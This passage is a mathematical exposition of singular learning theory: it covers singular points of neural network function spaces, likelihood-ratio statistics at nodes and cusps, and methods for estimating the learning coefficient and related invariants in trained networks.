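The two solutions differ in the directions in which they can change the function. A small change to f is a pair of quartic polynomials (g₁, g₂), with ten coefficients in all. Working out the derivatives gives the following conditions:

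- In both solutions, x³y and xy³ must have equal coefficients in g₁.
- In the plain solution, the coefficients of x³y and xy³ in g₂ must also add up to zero.
- In the rotated solution, x⁴ and y⁴ must instead have equal coefficients in g₁ − g₂.

Each solution can therefore produce an eight-dimensional space of changes. The two spaces share seven dimensions and together span nine. The tangent cone of the neuromanifold at f is their union, and since a union of two different eight-dimensional spaces is not a linear space, f is a singular point. (Graziani's own count gives a span of ten, because it includes the solution with complex weights.)

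For example, adding a small multiple of x² + y² to the hidden value 2xy of the rotated solution changes the second output by a multiple of x³y + xy³. The plain solution cannot produce this change to first order. It can, however, add x⁴ − y⁴ to the second output without changing the first, which the rotated solution cannot do.

### Maximum likelihood and the tangent cone

The tangent cone of the neuromanifold determines how well the model can fit noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the highest log-likelihood in the model and the log-likelihood of the true function. In a regular model with d parameters, it approaches a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d.

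Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, explain what replaces this rule at a singular point, building on work by Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat. Start at the true distribution and move a distance ξ in a direction ω of the tangent cone, with the distance scaled so that the Fisher information along each direction is 1. For large n, the log-likelihood changes by

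√n ξ Y(ω) − nξ²/2,

where Y(ω) is a standard normal variable that measures how well the noise matches that direction. The best distance is Y(ω)/√n, which gains Y(ω)²/2. Maximum likelihood then picks the best direction, so the statistic approaches the largest value of Y(ω)² over the cone. (Amari and colleagues print an extra factor of 2 in the final formula, which does not follow from the line before it.) If the cone contains a direction but not its opposite, only positive values of Y(ω) count.

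In the two regressions above, this gives:

| True function | Tangent cone | λ | ν | Mean of the statistic | Threshold for a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth point | one line | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 3.84 |
| The node | two perpendicular lines | 1/2 | 0.68 | 1.64 | 5.00 |
| The cusp | a half-line | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2.71 |

At the node, the statistic is the larger of two independent squared normal variables, with mean 1 + 2/π. A test with the usual threshold of 3.84 would reject the true function there in 9.8 per cent of datasets instead of the intended 5 per cent.

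ν also registers the node, provided that the posterior covers both t = −1 and t = 1. The value 0.68 assumes that the prior gives them equal weight. In a neighbourhood of one of them alone, ν is 1/2.

In the ten-coefficient example, suppose the noise is independent and equally strong in every coefficient. The two solutions share seven directions, and the two remaining directions are perpendicular. The mean of the statistic is therefore 8.64, compared with 8 at a typical function.

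The shape of a cone matters as well as its dimension. Amari and colleagues study a model whose observations are normal with identity covariance and whose mean lies on a cone. In three dimensions, the mean is

ξ(1, c cos θ, c sin θ)/√(1 + c²),

where ξ and θ are the parameters and the constant c sets the width of the cone. K is ξ²/2 for every c, so at the apex λ = 1/2 and m = 1 whatever the width. Maximising over the directions gives a likelihood-ratio statistic with mean

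(1 + 2c + 2c²)/(1 + c²).

This mean is 2.5 for c = 1, compared with 2 for a regular model with two parameters. For a very narrow cone it is close to 1, because the cone is then almost a line.

The mean can even grow with n. Amari and colleagues report Fukumizu's result that it grows like log n for some multilayer perceptrons, and Hartigan's argument suggests growth like log log n for mixtures of normal distributions. Such models can fit noise in an unlimited number of nearly independent directions. A polynomial network of fixed size cannot, because its functions lie in a finite-dimensional space and the statistic cannot exceed the squared length of the noise in that space.

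The cone also qualifies the claim that singular points attract learning. Marchetti and colleagues note that the set of targets whose nearest function in the model is a given one can have extra dimensions when that function is a singular point. This happens at the cusp, where the best fit is almost always the tip whenever the noise pushes the coefficient of x₁ below zero, as it does in half of all large datasets. At the node the set is smaller than usual. A nearby target has a smooth point as its best fit if it lies on the line perpendicular to the curve at that point. The crossing is the best fit only for a target that lies on the perpendiculars to both branches there, and the only such target is the crossing itself.

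### The algorithm or the model class

The plain and rotated solutions are more plausibly different algorithms than the networks that computed zero in different ways, because every neuron in them contributes to the output and they use different intermediate quantities. One computes x² − y² and squares it, while the other gets the same square by subtracting (2xy)² from (x² + y²)², without ever computing x² − y². Someone could tell them apart by inspecting the second hidden layer.

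However, whether a network is at a node depends on the model class as well as the network itself. Suppose we freeze the first layer of the plain solution, so that its hidden values before squaring are always x and y. The network still computes the same function by the same steps. But the rotated solution is no longer available, and the remaining weights can produce every small change to the coefficients of x⁴, x²y² and y⁴ in both outputs, so the neuromanifold of the restricted model is smooth at f.

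The classification can depend on how one parametrizes the network, even when the set of functions stays the same. Graziani inserts an extra linear layer of three units before the first hidden layer. The network can compute the same functions as before, so f is still a singular point. But every function now has a solution that is not full, and f no longer counts as a singularity that arises without degenerate weights.

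A node gives information about a pair of algorithms rather than a single one, because it means that the same function has two solutions that no symmetry of the network connects. Data from f cannot settle which of the two a learner should use. With noise as above, the posterior odds between them contain a random factor whose logarithm has an average size of 0.64 for large n, so the data typically favour one solution by a factor of about two, however many observations there are.

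Adding a small term ε(x³y + xy³) to the target's second output would favor the rotated solution, which can adjust its weights to produce the new function exactly. The plain solution would keep an excess loss of about ε² if the noise has variance 1. The posterior mass near it would then shrink roughly like exp(−nε²), or by a factor of about 20,000 for ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000.

It is unclear how common such pairs are. Graziani confirmed by computer that nineteen networks with two consecutive squaring layers, with widths of up to seven, have nodes of this kind. The construction relies on squares because, if the second hidden layer uses cubes or higher powers, no third combination of two such powers is again a power, by the polynomial version of Fermat's last theorem. Depth is not essential, though, since over the complex numbers, a network with three inputs, one output and a single hidden layer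 of 14 units that raise their input to the eighth power can compute a particular function with two entirely different sets of hidden units.

For sufficiently high powers, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling, unless the network is a subnetwork. Kohn and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Finkel and co-authors. In these networks, two solutions that compute the same function and have no inactive or redundant neurons differ only by reordering and rescaling. They therefore count as the same algorithm, and there is no difference between them for a geometric invariant to detect.

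## Estimating the invariants in trained networks

Nobody can write down a resolution of K for a trained network of realistic size, so researchers have to estimate the invariants from measurements. They can measure the loss at parameters sampled near the trained one, or how quickly the network's predictions change along chosen lines in parameter space. Sampling gives useful estimates of λ, but m and ν are much harder to estimate.

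### Sampling λ around a trained parameter

The standard estimator of the local λ, by Lau and colleagues, adapts a method of Watanabe's. It uses a posterior at inverse temperature β, with density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)). Near a solution with m = 1, the prior density of K at a small value t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβt). So nβK has a gamma distribution with mean λ, and multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. Watanabe chose β = 1/log n. The total excess loss is then about λ log n, and noise in the data has a smaller effect.

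For a trained parameter w*, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute the training loss Lₙ(w*).
2. Add the penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² to nβLₙ(w), so that the samples stay near w*.
3. Start at w* and repeatedly change w by (ε/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus normal noise of variance ε in each coordinate. Here ε is the step size, and L is the loss on a small random batch of data.
4. Average Lₙ over the samples, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

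The third step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each update needs only one gradient on a small batch, however large the dataset, but using batches removes the guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution. Furman and Lau therefore compared this method with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points.

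They also tested the estimator on deep linear networks, using Aoyagi's exact values. They drew the depth, widths and weights at random, and in half of the cases reduced the rank of a weight matrix. The estimates stayed close to the exact values for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including networks they had first trained by gradient descent. However, the exact values are global, while the estimates are local. The two agree if the true map has the highest rank that the widths allow, but can differ if its rank is lower.

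For non-linear networks, there are hardly any exact values to compare estimates with. In the small polynomial networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, estimates with a fixed sampler setting were up to 75 per cent too low. A weaker test is to change the weights without changing the network's function or λ, and check that the estimate stays the same. In a ReLU network, this can be done by multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it. Furman and Lau varied this constant over eight orders of magnitude and the estimate did not change, but to keep it constant they had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand.

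Tuning takes most of the computing time. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tried 25 combinations of settings on a small transformer that does modular addition. The search and the final estimate together took 453 seconds and gave λ = 116.7 ± 2.2. With the same settings, the sampler failed to converge on a second network and returned 157 ± 57. Shirodkar also tuned the settings separately for each of eighteen checkpoints of such transformers, and only eleven runs converged to a positive value. A negative value means that the samples have a lower average loss than the trained parameter, which is impossible if that parameter is a minimum of the loss in the region sampled.

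### Sensitivity to patterns in the data

A converged estimate may still miss part of the structure in the data. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) analyse models that predict how a text continues. They treat the probabilities of each continuation after each context as a linear map and apply a singular value decomposition. Each resulting mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. Dropping the weak modes leaves an "effective" distribution.

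They prove, under assumptions, that estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The main assumption is that the network's gradients barely depend on the many weak modes. Because the sampler follows these gradients, it explores nearly the same region whether or not those modes are present. The estimate therefore describes the geometry for the effective distribution, which leaves out the weak modes. This would explain why estimates can be stable at a trained parameter that does not exactly minimise the expected loss.

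The temperature determines which patterns affect the estimate. The samples have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ). For n = 10⁶, β = 1/log n and λ = 100, this is 0.0014, so a pattern that changes the loss by much less than that has little influence on the estimate. Raising β makes the estimate sensitive to patterns with smaller effects on the loss. Practitioners often use values of β other than 1/log n because the sampler behaves better, and Watanabe's theorem allows any constant multiple of 1/log n. But two networks that differ only in how they treat a rare pattern may have the same estimate at one temperature and different estimates at another.

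### Why one estimate cannot reveal m

Between n = 10⁴ and n = 10⁶, log n grows by 4.6 and log log n by only 0.41. Over this range, raising m by one changes the free energy about as much as lowering λ by 0.09. A single value of the free energy is even less informative, because it also contains an unknown constant.

The sampling estimator has the same problem. For the crossing K = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, with K in place of the training loss, the estimate comes out at

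1/2 − 1/(log nβ + 1.96).

At n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, this estimate is 0.42, which a solution with λ = 0.42 and m = 1 could also give. Repeating the estimate at other temperatures helps a little, since it rises from 0.35 at nβ = 100 to 0.44 at nβ = 10⁶, but later poles of the zeta function can also cause a drift. In a network where λ is about 117 with an uncertainty of 2.2, the effect of one crossing would be too small to detect. A large m would cause a noticeable error in the estimate of λ. For example, a hundred independent crossings would turn a λ of 50 into an estimate of about 42.

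Toru Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* uses the variance of the log-likelihood instead of its mean. A gamma distribution with mean λ also has variance λ, so

λ ≈ β² · Var[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n.

This avoids subtracting the loss at the trained parameter, which helps when that parameter is not quite a minimum. Imai tested the estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, where λ is exactly 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the average estimate was 0.835 for n = 50 and 0.764 for n = 1,000. Single estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.14, and averaging over 100 datasets reduced it to 0.013.

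The estimator can be computed without knowing m, but like the mean it is slightly too low when m exceeds 1. Imai's results for reduced-rank regression show roughly how large this error is. The exact values of λ in his table, from 5.5 to 17.5, are those for six inputs and six outputs. In that case, m = 2 whenever the model rank and the true rank differ by an odd number.

| Model rank minus true rank | m | Number of cases | Average shortfall of the estimate |
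|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 1 or 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.23 |

The shortfall is largest where m = 2, as expected, but the difference from other singular cases is only 0.07. Without the exact λ for comparison, nobody could have inferred m from these estimates.

When Imai uses the estimates to choose between models, he leaves out the factor containing m, which amounts to assuming m = 1. In his simulations of reduced-rank regression, this criterion performed about as well as sBIC with the exact λ and m. He leaves estimating m to future work.

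### The functional variance near a trained parameter

One estimates ν by halving the functional variance computed from samples at β = 1. This requires the log-likelihood of every data point for every sample, whereas estimating λ requires only the average loss. The estimate also varies between datasets, but ν is defined as an average over them.

The estimator works well when the posterior is exact. Shirodkar tested it on the regression s^k with normal noise, averaging over 300 datasets of 500 to 4,000 points. The estimates were between 0.167 and 0.178 for k = 2, where the theoretical value is 0.173, and between 0.275 and 0.289 for k = 3, where it is 0.278.

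The variances have to be computed separately for each data point, because the variance of the total log-likelihood is the specific heat, λ + ν′(1). In Imai's mixture with n = 1,000, the variance of the total averaged 0.786, which is 0.02 more than his estimate of λ. This difference is close to the 0.03 that a single direction of order 2 should add.

For a trained network, the sampler also has to stay near w*, and this lowers the estimate of ν. In a regular model, a direction in which the loss has curvature h contributes

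½ · nh/(nh + γ)

to ν, instead of ½. With n = 10,000 and γ = 100, a direction of curvature 0.01 contributes 0.25. The estimate of λ suffers more, because nβ replaces n in the formula. At β = 1/log n, the same direction contributes only 0.05. Confinement therefore removes directions of low curvature from both estimates, but not equally, and a comparison of λ with ν can partly reflect the choice of γ.

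In a singular model, confinement can also change the estimate because ν depends on the neighbourhood. The penalty keeps each weight within roughly 1/√γ of its trained value, or 0.1 for γ = 100. At the node in the previous section, a sampler that starts in one family of solutions and stays there would give 0.50 instead of 0.68. An estimate of ν therefore means little without the value of γ. The centre of the neighbourhood also depends on the dataset, because training fits some of the noise.

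### Orders of vanishing from Fisher information

Two preprints from 2026, *Dead Directions* and *Measuring Dead Directions*, propose a way to find the order of vanishing without sampling. A dead direction is one along which the Fisher information falls to zero at the solution. In the regression s^k e(x), the divergence K is proportional to s^(2k). The derivative of the prediction with respect to s is k s^(k−1) e(x), and the Fisher information is its mean square, so it is proportional to

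s^(2(k−1)).

A log-log plot of Fisher information against distance is a straight line with slope 2(k − 1), so the slope gives k. *Dead Directions* proves the same rate for general models along a path that approaches the zero set. Applying this result layer by layer requires that the dead direction be the same coordinate in every layer and that training follow a suitable path. The second preprint drops both conditions and works from a single saved set of weights.

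The method first looks for a candidate direction in the covariance matrices of each layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs. Eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues indicate directions that the network does not use. The method then moves the weights 16 different distances along the candidate, from 0.01 to 0.5, computes the Fisher information at each, and fits a straight line over the range where the line fits best. It accepts an order only if the fit is very good.

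The main test case is a dead unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero. If both grow in proportion to t, the unit's output grows like t² for ReLU or GELU activations and like t³ for squared ReLU, so k can be predicted from the activation before any measurement. In a linear network whose product of weight matrices loses rank, the predicted order is the depth.

| Trained network | Predicted order | Measured order |
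|---|---|---|
| Linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers | 3, 4, 5 | 3.00, 4.02, 5.07 |
| Convolutional network, ReLU or GELU | 2 | 2.00 |
| Convolutional network, squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |
| Transformer for modular addition, GELU | 2 | 1.99 to 2.07 |
| Transformer for modular addition, squared ReLU | 3 | 2.99 to 3.00 |
| Vision transformer, GELU | 2 | 2.02 to 2.03 |
| Vision transformer, squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |

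Shirodkar trained the six-block vision transformer on 100 classes of images with three random seeds. One scan of the modular-addition transformer took 18 seconds.

The method only works where a dead direction has formed. DINOv2, a larger vision transformer, had no dead units when fine-tuned on small images. Its flat directions came from symmetries of the architecture. Some of these produce a slope of 2, the same as a dead ReLU unit, and only their far smaller Fisher information distinguishes them from dead units. Results for networks that do have dead units agree well with the predictions. The order confirms that a unit is dead, but it depends only on the activation or the depth, so it contains no information about what the other units compute.

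### From the order to λ, m and ν

Where the zero set is smooth, *Dead Directions* converts orders into λ with the same rule as Kurumadani's formula, which assigns 1/(2k) to a direction of order k. A dead unit usually lies where the zero set is not smooth, because the output stays at zero if either the unit's incoming or outgoing weights are zero. The rule can give the wrong λ there. For example, the network ba²x² has output t³x² along the line a = b = t, so the order is 3 and the rule gives 1/6, but λ at the origin is 1/4.

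Shirodkar notes the same mismatch for a chain of L single weights, where the scan gives order L although λ is 1/2. Correcting it requires knowing which zero sets cross. With that information, the method reproduced the exact λ and m of twelve simple models. On linear networks with wider layers, the automatic version gave wrong values because the components of the zero set are curved and do not line up with the coordinates.

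For whole networks, Shirodkar tried a shortcut that takes half the number of hidden units in the feed-forward layers and subtracts (1/2 − 1/(2k)) for each dead unit. For seven modular-addition transformers, this gave values near 8,000, while the sampler's estimates ranged from 42 to 151. Both methods ranked the five networks trained with one optimiser above the two trained with another, but their values moved in opposite directions among checkpoints of the same training run.

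The method estimates m by counting the dead directions of the dominant order. This count equals m only if all those directions belong to a single normal crossing. In one transformer, the count grew from 188 to 562 during training, while the measured order stayed near 3. Shirodkar reports such counts as the dimension of the dead subspace and claims to recover m only in constructed models. This caution is justified because a crossing corresponds to a product of losses, whereas separate units may contribute a sum. If squared-ReLU units, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, affected the output independently, each unit would have a loss like b²a⁴, with m = 1. By Lin's rule for sums, the combined loss of 562 such units would also have m = 1.

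For ν, the order gives the theoretical value for a single isolated direction. Shirodkar finds that the realised value can be lower when the rest of the network can produce similar changes in the output. The evidence is a regression with two parameters,

b g(x) + s^k c(x),

where b is an ordinary coefficient and s has order k. The contribution of s to the measured ν matched the theory when g and c were uncorrelated, and fell as their correlation grew. In the trained vision transformers, the corresponding overlap was between 0.62 and 0.81, within the range where the contribution had fallen in the regression. From this Shirodkar infers that ν in those networks is below the theoretical value, but the inference rests on the overlap and not on a measured functional variance.

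The large-n theory does not predict this fall. If the correlation is ρ, we can take b + ρs^k as the ordinary coefficient, and s then multiplies only the part of c that is uncorrelated with g. This part is smaller than c by a constant factor, which does not affect ν. Unless c and g are completely correlated, the contribution should therefore return to its theoretical value as n grows. The measured fall must have another cause, possibly the finite sample, the prior or the way the total is divided between the two parameters.

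Tejas Pradeep Shirodkar wrote both preprints alone, and neither reports an independent replication. The second also reuses training runs and methods from his related papers. Its results agree with known orders, which is good evidence that the slope measurement works, but inferring the invariants of a whole trained network from orders still needs independent tests.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

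A more basic objection to all these estimates is that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. A solution with low λ may be rare in training if the path from the initial weights seldom leads to it.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, reply that gradient descent with noise and a constant step size can often be approximated by a posterior at some temperature. They study grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted the training data. In their account, λ determines which of two solutions the posterior prefers, and the dynamics of training determine when the network moves from one to the other. For a network with H squaring units that adds numbers modulo p, they derive

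λ = H(3p − 1)/2

at a typical solution, as long as H is not too large. The estimated λ tracked the onset of good performance on new data.

This answers only part of the objection. Langevin dynamics adds equal noise in all directions, whereas the noise from random batches depends on the data and vanishes where the network fits every example exactly. Grokking also happens on a fixed dataset, while the free energy formula describes what happens as n grows. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this second difference, and they study the timing of the transition experimentally rather than deriving it from the theory.

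Another reply does without the posterior. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, note that the existing theory of the global λ is limited to Bayesian methods. They prove that the familiar bound on the Hessian rank, which is at most 2λ, holds at any local minimum of the expected loss, however training found it. They also bound the number of functions needed to approximate, to within τ, every loss function that parameters near a solution can produce. The bound is

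(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants and τ must be larger than ρ. A small λ therefore limits the variety of functions near a solution, which is a standard way to control the gap between training and test error.

The bound would fail without the lower limit on τ. Near a = 0, b = 1/2, the network ba²x² can produce an interval of functions cx². The number of functions needed to cover this interval grows like 1/τ as τ shrinks, but with λ = 1/4 the bound would grow only like 1/√τ. The result therefore holds at a fixed resolution and does not show that λ is a dimension of the set of nearby functions.

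Shirodkar's experiments show how much the optimiser can matter. When a modular-addition transformer was trained with Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates to the weight matrices, none of the 24 directions examined had a clear order. With a different orthogonalisation step, 23 of 24 did. In another set of transformers, all of which had learned modular addition, the estimated λ of the feed-forward block was 756 after plain stochastic gradient descent and 23 after AdamW, a common adaptive optimiser. At equal loss, the posterior would give much more weight to the solution with the lower λ. The plain runs did not use weight decay, which acts like a change of prior, and this may explain part of the difference. An estimate of λ at a trained parameter is meaningful whichever optimiser produced the parameter, but it does not explain why training ended there.

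### Networks with equal λ

None of these experiments compares two trained networks with equal λ by a second invariant. The closest is Shirodkar's comparison of seven optimisers on modular addition, which lists an order, an estimate of λ for the feed-forward block and a quantity called ν for most of the networks. Two of the networks have similar estimates of λ but different orders. The one trained with AdamW has an estimate of 23 and an order of 3, and the one trained with Muon and weight decay has an estimate of 27 and an order of 2.

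This pair falls short of the comparison in several ways. The λ values are unequal, and they are medians over three seeds for only one block. The order is that of the least active hidden unit, and Shirodkar attributes the value near 2 to that unit losing its input. The quantity listed as ν comes from the training loss curve instead of a posterior variance, and the table doesn't list it for this pair's Muon network. All the networks had learned the task almost perfectly, and the comparison does not establish whether these two add numbers by different methods.
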